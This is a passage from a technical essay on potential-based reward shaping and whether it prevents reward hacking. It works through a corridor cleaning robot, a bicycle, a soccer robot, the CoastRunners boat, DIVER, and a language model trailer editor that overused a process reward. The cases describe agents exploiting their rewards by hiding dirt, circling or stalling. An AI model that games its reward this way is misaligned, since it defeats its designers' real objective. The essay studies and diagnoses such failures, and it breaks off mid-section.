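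However, the equality between shaped and unshaped proxies does not depend on the strict definition. Karwowski and colleagues varied the pressure using either Boltzmann-rational policies or policies that earn a bonus for randomness. Skalse and colleagues prove in their paper on invariance that potential-based shaping leaves both kinds of policy unchanged. Shaping every proxy in the experiment would therefore have produced the same policies at every level of pressure, and the same 19.3%.

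Shaping also makes no difference under other relaxed versions of the definition. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* suggests counting a pair of policies only if their intended returns differ by more than some margin ε. In the corridor, that difference is 6.48 with or without shaping. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which also calls the original definition particularly strict, applies it to just two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for an estimated reward. Shaping the estimated reward cannot change the result of that comparison.

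*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy reward at each step must correlate with the true reward across the states and actions that this policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy achieves. In the paper's traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true reward penalises total commuting time. The two rewards correlate under human driving. The trained policy raised the average speed by having autonomous cars block the motorway on-ramps, which left the cars behind them stuck.

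Shaping cannot change whether an optimal policy for the proxy does worse than the base policy on the intended objective, because the optimal policies and their intended returns stay the same. But it can change the correlation between the proxy and the intended reward, which depends on the reward for each step. Take "always go left" as the base policy in the corridor. On its path the proxy and the intended reward are identical, so their correlation is 1. With the designer's potential, the shaped proxy gives reward on the first two moves and none on the third, when the intended reward arrives. The correlation falls to about −0.14, counting the time after the episode as steps without reward. Under a strict reading of the definition, the shaped proxy is no longer a correlated proxy, so the robot's behavior no longer counts as reward hacking, even though the robot still hides the dirt and the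 intended return still falls from 6.48 to 0.

It is therefore safer to measure the correlation on the base reward, before adding any shaping. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that designers often derive proxies from noisy or limited data, so even this measurement may be uncertain.

Shaping can matter under one kind of definition that Skalse and colleagues propose for future work, which would weight each misranked pair of policies by how likely the agent is to encounter it during training. Shaping doesn't change which pairs are misranked, but its purpose is to change which policies a learning agent tries and in what order.

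## How shaping can bring an exploit sooner, or only delay it

The order in which an agent tries policies depends on how it learns. *Q-learning*, one of the standard algorithms, keeps a table with an estimated Q-value for each action in each state. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm changes one entry of the table:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

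The expression in square brackets is the error, the difference between the new estimate of the action's value from this step and the previous value in the table. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference the algorithm removes in each update. Designers often set the table's initial values to zero.

### Shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora compares two Q-learners. One receives shaping rewards and starts from a table Q₀. The other receives only the base reward and starts from Q₀ with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. If both go through the same sequence of steps, their tables change by exactly the same amounts.

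The proof is by induction. Suppose the two tables have changed equally so far, so the second is still higher by Φ. On the next step the errors are:

- with shaping: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)
- with the raised table: r + γ max [Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)]

Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, so it can move outside the maximum, which makes the two expressions identical. The tables therefore continue to differ by exactly Φ.

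The two learners also choose actions in the same way if their rule for choosing depends only on the differences between a state's entries. Wiewiora notes that nearly all the usual rules do. These include the *greedy* rule, which picks the action with the highest entry, and the *ε-greedy* rule, which does the same except on a small fraction ε of steps, when it picks at random. The result extends to related algorithms, but it requires a fixed potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that if the potential changes during training, the optimal policies stay the same, but no change to the starting table reproduces the course of learning.

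A fixed potential works like a set of initial value estimates that the designer writes into the table before training. Training on the base reward then corrects these estimates entry by entry. If the agent keeps trying every action, the initial estimates eventually stop mattering, and the learned ranking of actions depends only on the base reward.

### Where a gain in speed can come from

Many algorithms adjust the policy directly instead of reading it off a table. They make an action more likely if it is better than the policy's average behaviour in that state, and less likely if it is worse. The measure of this is the *advantage*, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q and V are now the expected returns under the current policy, with and without fixing the first action. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, show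 that shaping cannot change it. Shaping lowers both Q(s,a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so

A′(s,a) = [Q(s,a) − Φ(s)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = A(s,a).

Potential-based shaping leaves the advantages unchanged for every policy, not only optimal ones. An algorithm that used the exact advantages would therefore make the same policy updates with or without shaping, and would reach an exploit equally fast.

Shaping can therefore only speed up learning because the learner's knowledge is incomplete. With shaping, the learner may start from better or worse values, happen to try more useful actions, or estimate advantages more accurately from the same experience.

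Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, separate the first two of these. They define a measure of how easily simple random exploration can reveal that a policy is not the best. For problems small enough to store in a table, the measure depends on the reward only through the returns of policies. Their version of shaping has zero potential at the start and the end, which leaves every return unchanged, so the measure stays the same too. They acknowledge that this may seem surprising, given how well shaping works in practice, and attribute the practical gains to starting values.

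In one example, an agent moves down a binary tree, choosing left or right at each level, and only one leaf gives a reward. Shaping adds a potential of 1 to each state below the root on the path to that leaf. The agent then gains 1 point for a correct first choice, loses 1 point if it later leaves the path, and gets no shaping reward for any other step.

If the table starts at zero, the entry for the first correct choice rises above zero as soon as the agent tries it. At later levels, a wrong turn's entry becomes negative once the agent tries it, while the correct turn's entry is still zero, so the greedy choice is then correct. An ε-greedy learner therefore finds the whole path in on the order of H/ε episodes, where H is the number of levels. If the table starts at −1, the outcome of a wrong turn matches its existing entry, so the entry does not change. The learner cannot tell the two turns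 apart until it follows the whole path by chance, which takes at least about 2^(H−2) episodes. With 20 levels, ε at 0.1 and the same shaping term, the learner needs on the order of 200 episodes to find the path if the table starts at zero, and at least about 262,000 if it starts at −1.

For every choice after the first, starting values of zero are *optimistic*, because no untried action looks worse than it is, whereas starting values of −1 are *pessimistic* about the correct path. *RED* (Li et al., 2024) uses the same two words for a term that depends only on the prompt in its shaped rewards for language models. None of this depends on why the leaf has a reward, so if the leaf were an exploit of the base reward, a helpful potential would bring the agent there just as quickly.

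### A potential equal to the proxy's own values

The corridor is small enough to follow the learning in detail. It gives 8 points of proxy reward for removing the dirt at −3 and 10 for hiding it at 3. The learner is a greedy Q-learner that starts with all Q-values at zero and breaks ties at random.

Without shaping, every reward is zero until the robot reaches an end. All entries stay tied until then, so the robot wanders for nine moves on average and is equally likely to reach either end. Reaching an end changes only the entry for the last move. In later episodes, that value spreads back towards the start one position at a time. The entry for going right from the start cannot rise above zero before the third episode. If the robot reaches the dirt first, it may well learn to remove the dirt before it learns anything about hiding it.

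Now let Φ be the optimal value of each position under the proxy, with zero at both ends. The shaped rewards are:

| Position | Φ | Reward for a step left | Reward for a step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8 | 0, removing the dirt | −1.439 |
| −1 | 7.29 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 0 | 8.1 | −1.539 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | −1.71 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | −1.9 | 0, hiding the dirt |

At every position, the proxy's optimal action has a shaped reward of exactly zero and the other action has a lower one, because each shaped reward here is the action's advantage under the proxy's optimal policy. The entry for an optimal action therefore stays at zero. The entry for any other action falls below zero the first time the robot tries it, and the greedy rule then avoids that action.

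The robot therefore makes at most one wrong step at each of the five positions in all of its training. It has to step left from the start to reach the dirt, so it can remove the dirt in at most one episode. Even in the first episode, it hides the dirt with probability 107/128 (about 84%), compared with 50% without shaping.

Once the robot has tried one step left from each of 0, 1 and 2, the greedy policy from the start leads straight to the hiding place, even if the robot has never been there or seen the reward for hiding. The potential provides the information that the robot would otherwise have to get from the 10 points.

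This potential is ideal by the usual standard, so a careful designer could well choose it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* notes that setting Φ to the optimal values makes all the optimal shaped values zero and learning easy, and it suggests that designers try to approximate those values. In its gridworld, where a move succeeds with probability 0.8, the potential is minus a rough estimate of the steps still needed, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. This works well because the reward measures reaching the goal, which is what the designer wants.

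Adamczyk and colleagues object that the suggestion is circular, since a designer who knew the optimal values would have solved the problem. Their method builds the potential from the agent's current value estimates. This removes the need for outside knowledge, but the agent learns those estimates from the base reward. If that reward is misspecified, the potential becomes a better forecast of the exploit's value as training continues, and no human judgement about the task goes into it.

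Even a potential equal to the optimal values does not guarantee fast learning. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid with this potential. It had not converged after 100,000 training steps when its starting values were all −1 or all 1, but it converged quickly when they were all 0. Starting values of 1 make every untried action look better than the optimal one, so the agent has to try them all, possibly many times. Values that are too low lead it to repeat whatever it tried first. The paper proposes shifting the potential by a constant that suits the starting values and the ordinary step reward. If the base reward is misspecified, tuning the shaping this way also changes how quickly the agent finds the exploit.

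Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, instead describe the benefit in terms of the *reward horizon*, which is roughly the number of decisions an agent must look ahead to identify the best first action. They prove that the experience needed by a simple algorithm of their own grows exponentially with this horizon but does not depend on the total number of states. From the start of the corridor, the horizon is three steps without shaping, and the potential above reduces it to one. The best first action is the best one for the base reward, so a shorter horizon also means the agent needs less lookahead to decide to hide the dirt.

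### A potential that favours removing the dirt

Designers usually have the intended objective in mind when they write a potential. Suppose the corridor's designer takes the values above and reverses them, so that Φ is 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 and 8 at positions −2 to 2. The two direct walks now earn:

| | Left, removing the dirt | Right, hiding the dirt |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 | 0.9 × 7.29 − 8.1 = −1.539 |
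| Second step | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0.9 × 8 − 7.29 = −0.09 |
| Third step | 8 − 10 = −2 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Shaped return | −1.62 | 0 |

The returns are the same as with the first potential, because Φ is 8.1 at the start in both cases. Only the timing of the rewards has changed. The first two steps favour the dirt, and the last step cancels everything they added.

This helps early in training. Until the robot reaches an end, its experience is the mirror image of what it was under the first potential, so in the first episode it removes the dirt with a probability of about 84%. By Wiewiora's result, it behaves like an unshaped learner whose table starts with 10 points for removing the dirt and 8 for hiding it. But removing the dirt earns only 8, so the entry for the last step left starts to fall, and the fall spreads back to −1 and then to the start. If the robot reaches the hiding place even once,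 the entry there begins to rise from 8 towards 10. With enough exploration, going right from the start ends up 1.539 points ahead of going left, the same margin as without shaping.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that in tasks with a goal, the incentive to finish in the goal state has to come from the original reward, because potential-based shaping cannot create it. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the shaped problem keeps the same ordering of policies whether or not the potential is correct, so a better potential doesn't help either. This is reassuring when the potential is wrong and the base reward is right, but in the corridor the base reward is wrong, and even a correct potential cannot change the ordering it sets.

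How long the honest phase lasts depends partly on how the algorithm estimates advantages. The method of Schulman and colleagues treats an estimate of the value function as a potential and adds up the shaped rewards that follow an action, multiplying each by an extra factor λ for every step of delay. If the reversed potential serves as the value estimate, going left looks better by 1.539 when λ is 0 and only the first step counts, while going right looks better by 1.62 when λ is 1 and the full returns count. The order of the two direct walks switches at a λ of about 0.70. In practice the algorithm also keeps correcting its value estimate, so the reversed potential misleads it less over time.

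The delay can be much longer in a larger environment. Wiewiora warns that if starting values are below the optimal ones, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal, whereas optimistic values keep the time polynomial in deterministic environments. A potential that is low all around an exploit acts like low starting values there, so the agent has little reason to go near the exploit and may not find it during training.

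*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar but accidental effect in one of its gridworld experiments. In some runs with a strongly shifted potential, the agent kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had timed out, and it did not learn to reach the goal within the 250,000 training steps. In other runs with the same settings, it learned very quickly. In theory, the stuck agents would eventually have escaped.

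For that experiment, getting stuck was a failure. If the goal the agent failed to reach had been an exploit, the same runs would have looked like a success, and a designer might have concluded that the potential had repaired the reward. A longer run, more exploration or a different random seed could then have led the agent to the exploit without any change to the reward. A well-meant potential is therefore somewhat dangerous when testing the base reward, because good behaviour in a short run may only mean that the agent hasn't corrected its starting guess yet.

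### Can early stopping make the delay permanent?

Because training is finite, a designer could use a potential that favours the intended behaviour and stop before the exploit takes over. This can work in the corridor, but it is hard to know when to stop, because the exploit doesn't show up as a problem in the shaped return. When the robot switches from removing the dirt to hiding it, the shaped return rises from −1.62 to 0 and the proxy return rises by the same amount, so both look like progress. Only the intended return, which falls to zero, shows that something has gone wrong.

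Karwowski and colleagues give a stopping rule that provably prevents such a fall without measuring the intended return during training. The designer must supply an angle θ, which is the furthest that the intended reward could be from the proxy. The angle is 0 when the two rank all policies identically. Training stops when

(gain in proxy return) ÷ (change in visit frequencies) < sin θ × (size of the proxy reward).

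Early in optimisation, a small change in behaviour raises the proxy return a lot, so it must also raise the return under any intended reward close to the proxy. Later, the same amount of change raises the proxy return less, until further change could lower the return under some reward within the angle θ of the proxy. The rule stops optimisation at that point, assuming that the optimiser's gains shrink steadily in this way.

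In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall in the true return, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designer sets θ too low, the worst-case result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. The rule therefore still needs information about the intended objective, in the form of a bound on how wrong the proxy is. They suggest estimating this bound from expert judgements or from the data behind a learned reward. Shaping the proxy provides none of this information. It changes neither the difference in return between two policies nor the angle, so the test gives the same result for any given pair of policies.

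Evidence from language-model training points the same way, though some of it is simulated. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, simulated a computing service that trains language models for many customers, including runs that optimise a reward model. In 60% of those runs, the score on a separate evaluation rose to a peak and then declined, while the other 40% stayed healthy. The researchers compared several rules for stopping a run:

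| Rule | Over-optimised runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at a fixed point in training | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop after two declines in a row on the separate evaluation | 99.3% | 1.5% |

The training loss barely distinguished the two kinds of run because it levelled off at about the same point in both. The separate evaluation did distinguish them, but partly because the simulation defines over-optimisation by a decline in that evaluation. A real benchmark may itself be a poor measure of what the developers want. The frequency of evaluation also matters. When evaluations came only after every 30% of training, the rule saved less than 1% of the planned computation.

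A designer may not need to measure the intended objective directly at every check. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Stopping this way substantially improved the win rates of a model trained with a standard reward model, and worked better than the common alternative of penalising the model for moving away from where it started. Someone still has to establish that such a detector responds to real failures. In this work, GPT-4 both judged the final answers and identified the hacked ones, so its judgements stood in for the intended objective.

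In each case the protection comes from the decision to stop and the information behind it. An unshaped learner can also stop early. A potential can make stopping easier or harder by changing how long the honest policy stays ahead. If the corridor's designer ran a single episode, the robot would remove the dirt with probability 84% under the reversed potential, 50% with no shaping, and 16% under the potential equal to the proxy's values, even though the theorem applies equally to all three.

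## Recorded failures: which reward was exploited

Whether potential-based shaping would have prevented a reported failure depends on which reward the agent exploited. The answer is fairly clear for most of the well-known cases, but published accounts disagree about one involving a racing boat.

### Bonuses for going round in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned reward for progress towards the goal but received no penalty for riding away from it. As a result, the bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to Toryn Klassen's slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

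Suppose the reward was one point per metre of progress towards the goal. If the circle has radius r and its centre is D metres from the goal, each lap takes the bicycle from D + r metres away to D − r metres and back. Riding in earns 2r points and riding out loses none, so the bicycle would earn 40 to 100 points a lap on circles of the reported size. Grześ explains that, in general, an agent gains by revisiting a rewarded area whenever leaving it carries no penalty.

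If potential-based shaping uses minus the distance to the goal as Φ, and γ is 1, moving away from the goal incurs a penalty of 2r points, which cancels the 2r points gained by moving toward it.

Klassen works through a smaller version, in which the bicycle moves forwards or backwards along a line of four positions with the goal at the end. The final move into the goal earns 100 points and every other move costs 1. The designer can add 3 points for each forward move, or give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9:

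| Added reward | One move forward | One move back | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 points for moving forward | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Change in potential | 2 | −4 | −2 |

With the plain bonus, the bicycle gains a point on every round trip, so enough round trips earn more than reaching the goal. With potentials instead, each round trip loses 2 points, as it did before shaping. Without discounting, potential-based shaping adds no net reward over any closed loop, because the loop begins and ends at the same potential.

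In the bicycle task, the base reward was for reaching the goal, and the best way to earn it was to ride there. The agent exploited the shaping term instead, and making that term potential-based would have removed the incentive to do so.

In Parr's version of the bicycle story, the extra reward is for balancing, and the agent goes in circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. This doesn't match what Randløv and Alstrøm wrote, but a bonus for balancing is also a shaping term, so the agent exploits a shaping reward in both versions.

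Parr's other example is a soccer robot. The base reward is for scoring goals, and the designer adds a reward for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates", touching the ball over and over without trying to score. Suppose each touch earns 1 point, the robot can touch the ball on every second step, and γ is 0.99. Touching the ball forever then returns 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99²), or about 50 points. If a goal ends the episode, the robot gets a higher return from touching the ball forever than from scoring a goal worth less than that, even if it could score immediately.

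Parr says these rewards are hard to balance, but the designer doesn't have to balance them if the potential is 1 while the robot touches the ball and 0 otherwise. Touching the ball then earns 0.99 points. Moving away on the next step loses 1 point, which discounting reduces to 0.99, so the two moves together earn nothing.

An agent can also collect extra reward repeatedly by standing still. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Burda and colleagues in which an agent received extra reward for visiting places where it could not predict what would happen next. The agent could get stuck in front of a screen that flashed random images. Forbes and colleagues convert such bonuses into potential-based form, and they state that their work mainly concerns tasks where the base reward is precisely known. The bicycle and soccer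 robot tasks fit that description.

Some shaping terms written by language models have the same fault. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping code for small grid worlds with keys, doors and lava. One of the two most common failures was "reward flooding", in which the agent accumulates shaping reward without completing the task. In one world with a strip of lava to avoid, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without shaping and 38.2% of the time with the model's first attempt. Wang and colleagues did not require the potential-based form, and they state that these rewards have no guarantee of policy invariance.

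### A video editor that ran out of time

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The model inspects footage and calls editing tools over multiple turns, then submits a result. Its base reward is a score between 0 and 1 for that result. For some tasks, the score comes from comparing the result with the released trailer. For others, a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judges the result and provides all or part of the score.

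One version of the training added a *process reward* to each turn's credit for the final result. This reward was a score for the turn from a third model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, weighted by 0.5. In another version, the weight stayed at 0.5 for 20 updates, fell to zero over the next ten, and remained there for the last 20.

| Training | Overall score | Runs cut off by a budget limit | Tool calls per run |
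|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 1.5% | 61.4 |
| Base reward only | 0.413 | 0.3% | 52.2 |
| Process reward, fixed weight | 0.334 | 44.1% | 165.8 |
| Process reward, faded to zero | 0.447 | 6.2% | 99.5 |

With the fixed weight, the model exploited the process reward, which is the shaping term here. That reward kept rising after update 30 while the base reward fell. The model kept gathering evidence and often ran out of budget before it submitted anything. On the task of choosing shots for a trailer it scored 0.482, and an editor that selected every shot would have scored 0.478. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the process reward encouraged good habits, such as looking at the footage, that the model later overused.

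Because the process reward was not a difference in potential, a redundant turn could earn a good mark that no later turn cancelled. In a potential-based version, the judge would rate the edit's progress, and the model would receive only the change in that rating. Looking at the same footage again would then earn nothing if the edit had not advanced. A run that hit its budget limit would lose whatever process reward it had gained, provided the potential was zero at the cut-off.

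Changing the judge's marks would not have been enough, however, because the training method credited each turn with its own process reward but not those of later turns. Potentials cancel only when the shaping rewards are summed across turns, so the method would also have had to credit each turn with the shaping rewards that followed it.

Fading the weight to zero is simpler. From update 30, the model trained on the base reward alone, so the shaping term could no longer affect which policy was optimal. Forbes and colleagues describe PIES, an earlier method based on the same principle, and note the drawback that the agent has to do without the shaping term for part of its training. For the video editor, the benefit outweighed this drawback. On the longest task, which adds sound and transitions to a rough cut, fading raised the score to 0.293, compared with 0.201 for the base reward alone and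 0.239 for the fixed weight. Some of the damage may have remained, since 6.2% of runs still hit a limit after 20 updates without any process reward.

Zhao and colleagues used the two reward curves from the fixed-weight run to choose when to fade the weight. They could do this because they trusted the base reward to show when the process reward had stopped helping.

### A diversity bonus with an invariance theorem

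*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* describes DIVER, a method that rewards a language model for solving mathematics problems in varied ways. The base reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The model writes eight responses to each problem, and each response's diversity d measures how much its wording or formulas differ from those of the other seven.

DIVER takes d as a potential. Each state is the text so far, each new token earns γd(s′) − d(s), and the paper states a theorem that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. It then adds up the rewards over a response of T tokens:

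total diversity reward = γᵀd(response) − d(question) = γᵀd(response),

because the diversity of the question is zero. The paper presents this as an advantage, since nobody has to compute the diversity of unfinished text.

But the proof of policy invariance requires γᵀd(response) to be zero. Grześ showed that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, and a response ends at its last token. If DIVER followed this rule, the total would be zero for every response. The training method uses only the total, so the diversity reward would have no effect. DIVER instead adds an ordinary bonus for diverse responses, which the theorem does not cover. Another problem is that d depends on the other seven responses, so the same text can have different potentials in different groups.

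DIVER supplements its theorem with safeguards. It caps the bonus, reduces its weight during training, and grants it only to correct responses. The paper's stated reason is that a model may over-exploit the bonus during training even if the optimal policies are unchanged, since diversity is much easier to achieve than correctness on a hard problem. That worry is reasonable for any shaping term, but DIVER needs these safeguards for a more basic reason, which is that its bonus can change the optimal policies.

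An experiment in the paper supports this. When the bonus went to all responses, or only to incorrect ones, accuracy on the test problems fell sharply and responses became extremely long. A length penalty stopped responses from getting longer, but accuracy stayed poor. The bonus worked well only when it was restricted to correct responses.

The restriction provides the protection that the paper attributes to the potential. An incorrect response receives 0 and a correct one at least 1, so diversity can't make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. The bonus is still not policy-invariant, because a model that always gave the same correct solution would be optimal under the base reward but not with the bonus. This change in the optimal policy is deliberate, since the bonus is meant to encourage varied solutions, and it seems useful. The best version of DIVER averaged 43.1 on six mathematics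 benchmarks, compared with 40.7 for similar training without the bonus.

### Two readings of a boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, knocking over three targets each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more on average than human players.

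Krakovna and colleagues use the boat to illustrate badly designed shaping. In their account, the intended goal was to finish the race, and the points were a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. Forbes and colleagues also list the boat among agents that hack a shaping reward.

If the base reward had included a reward for finishing, this reading would be right and the remedy would work. The designer could set the potential to the boat's progress along the course. A lap of the lagoon would end where it began, so it would earn no shaping reward and would delay the reward for finishing.

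In its own account, OpenAI does not mention a reward for finishing. Its researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race and trained the agent on it. On this account, the points were the base reward and there was no shaping term to repair. Set the average human score to 100, so that the agent's is 120, and suppose that the human players finish the race. Then add potential-based shaping for progress along the course, with a potential of c at the start and zero when the episode ends. Ignoring discounting, racing returns 100 − c and circling returns 120 − c, so circling is still ahead by 20 points.

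The first-hand account is the better evidence of what the agent trained on, so the agent probably exploited the base reward. Krakovna and colleagues are right that the points work like a badly designed shaping term for the intended race, but potential-based shaping could have helped only if someone had first written a reward for finishing.

### Taking the shaping term away

The two readings of the boat race suggest that a designer can test any shaped reward by removing the shaping term, finding the best policy for the remaining reward, and asking whether that policy would be acceptable.

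The test follows from policy invariance. Potential-based shaping cannot make an unacceptable policy optimal if all the optimal policies for the remaining reward are acceptable, and it cannot make an acceptable policy optimal if none of them are.

Every optimal policy needs to be acceptable, because several policies can tie. Suppose an agent riding a bicycle earns 100 points for reaching the goal, moves carry no penalty and γ is 1. Riding straight to the goal is optimal, but so is circling for an hour first. Potential-based shaping preserves the tie, so the designer would have to break it by changing the base reward, for example by subtracting points for each move.

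The results below come from applying the test to the recorded cases and to one more from Krakovna and colleagues. In that extra case, the designers wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead.

| Case | Reward left without shaping | Best policy for that reward | Acceptable? |
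|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Reaching the goal | Riding to the goal | Yes |
| Soccer robot | Scoring goals | Scoring goals | Yes |
| Video editor | Score for the finished edit | Whatever the graders rate highest | If the graders are reliable |
| DIVER | Correct final answer | Any response that ends in the right answer | Yes, if only the answer matters |
| Racing boat, by OpenAI's account | Game score | Circling, or something that scores even more | Not in a race |
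| Lego arm | Height of the block's bottom face | Turning the block over, or anything that lifts that face as high | No |

Circling therefore doesn't reliably show which reward the agent exploited. The bicycle circled because of its shaping term and the boat because of its base reward, while the Lego arm exploited its reward without circling.

Nobody can compute the best policy for trailer editing, but a designer investigating a known failure often does not need it. The designer can instead compare how the bad behaviour and the intended behaviour score on the base reward alone. In Klassen's example, circling never earns the 100 points for reaching the goal, so the base reward favours the intended behaviour and the shaping term is at fault. In the boat race, circling scores 120 and racing scores 100, so the base reward is at fault.

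Wang and colleagues automate a rough form of this comparison with a program that issues a warning if the average shaped return is above 0.5 while the agent completes the task less than 20% of the time. They call this a heuristic rather than proof of reward hacking, and it sometimes raises false alarms. It also depends on a sound measure of success. If the boat's designers had defined success as a high game score, the program would not have issued a warning.

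Another approximation is to train an agent without the shaping term and watch what it does, as Zhao and colleagues did with the base reward for video editing. A bad result is stronger evidence about the base reward than a good one, because an agent that behaves well may not have found the exploit yet. Zhao and colleagues also compared their trained models using the base reward's scoring, so their results can't show whether the models learned to get high scores from the graders instead of editing well.

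Whether a policy is acceptable also depends on the designer's purpose. Krakovna and colleagues point out that researchers who use a game to compare learning algorithms may not care whether an agent wins through a loophole. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for learning algorithms, and the run succeeded as a test of whether an algorithm could earn a high score.

### Limits of judging after the event

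An agent receives only the sum of the base reward and the shaping term. The boat would circle for the same points whether the designer thought of them as the task or as a hint, so we cannot tell from its behaviour alone which reward was at fault. To tell, we need to know what the designer wrote down and why. Later writers have changed the accounts of the bicycle and the boat, and for less famous cases there may be no first-hand account to check.

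The claim that potential-based shaping would have stopped the bicycle agent from circling is also a deduction. By the theorem, circling would no longer have been optimal, but the agent might still not have reached the goal in the time it had. Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the problem, but their success does not show how the original experiment would have gone with potential-based shaping.

Collections of failures don't show how common each kind is. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples by 2020 from existing lists and contributions. An exploit of the shaping term is relatively easy to notice because the base reward stays low while the shaped reward climbs. An exploit of the base reward raises both, so people discover it only if they watch the agent or measure the intended objective separately. The boat's exploit was easy to see because the boat was on fire, but a less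 visible one, such as a model flattering its graders, might never have been recorded.

To distinguish the two failures, a researcher needs to run the same agent with and without shaping and measure the intended objective separately, as the cleaning gridworld allows.

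## A controlled experiment: potential-based shaping on a sensor that can be fooled

In the cleaning gridworld, Osei combined a potential-based term with a deliberately misspecified base reward and counted deliveries to the bin separately. The sensor's score is the number of cells that look clean. The grid has 25 cells. The sensor ignores the one that holds the bin, and four of the others start dirty, so the score starts at 20 and cannot exceed 24. Before training an agent, Osei ran two hand-coded policies on 20 random layouts. One covered any dirt it stood on, and the other took each load of dirt to the bin. The covering policy had an average final score of 24.0 and made no deliveries, while the delivery policy had an average final score of 23.9 and averaged 3.6 deliveries.

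### Why covering wins under the base reward

The two policies almost tie on the final score, but the agent learns from discounted points, so it matters how early each point arrives. Suppose the robot is standing on dirt, the only other dirty cell is two moves away, and the bin is three moves from both. With γ at 0.95, the two routes compare as follows:

| Route | First point | Second point | Return |
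|---|---|---|---|
| Cover both cells | At once | 3 steps later | 1 + 0.95³ = 1.86 |
| Deliver the first load, then fetch the second | At once | 8 steps later | 1 + 0.95⁸ = 1.66 |

The trip to the bin earns nothing and delays the second point by five steps. Even if the bin lay directly on the way, emptying the load would still take one step.

Picking dirt up earns the same point as covering it, so the robot can pick up one load and keep it while covering everything else, without losing any reward. It could deliver that load once no dirt is left to score from. A policy that is optimal for the sensor can therefore make at most one of the four possible deliveries.

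### What the potential encouraged

Osei added shaping on the grounds that random exploration found neither route to reward in a practical amount of training. The potential is minus the distance to the nearest dirt until the robot is loaded, and then minus the length of a trip to the bin and on to the nearest remaining dirt. A loaded robot therefore gains shaping reward for approaching the bin, which is the intended behavior.

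However, the potential gives no such help when the robot is choosing between the vacuum and the rug. In the example above, the robot's potential is 0 while it stands on the dirt. Covering lowers it to −2, the distance to the other dirty cell. Picking the dirt up lowers it to −6, because the robot now has to go by way of the bin. Osei multiplies the shaping term by 0.2, so the immediate rewards are:

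- covering: 1 + 0.2 × 0.95 × (−2) = 0.62
- picking up: 1 + 0.2 × 0.95 × (−6) = −0.14

The robot recovers the larger loss if it completes the trip, so the full returns still differ by the same amount as without shaping. But in this example, the robot is at first rewarded for covering dirt and not for picking it up. On a layout with a shorter trip, picking up may also bring an immediate reward, but never a larger one than covering, since a trip via the bin can't be shorter than going straight to the nearest dirt. The potential helps a loaded robot deliver dirt, but gives an unloaded one no early reason to pick dirt up instead of covering it.

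The theorem requires the potential to be set to zero when time runs out, and Osei does not mention doing this. Skipping this step could not make delivering the better policy here. The potential is never positive, so any leftover term can only lower a return, and the term is zero for a robot that has covered everything because there is no remaining dirt to measure a distance to.

### What the agent learned

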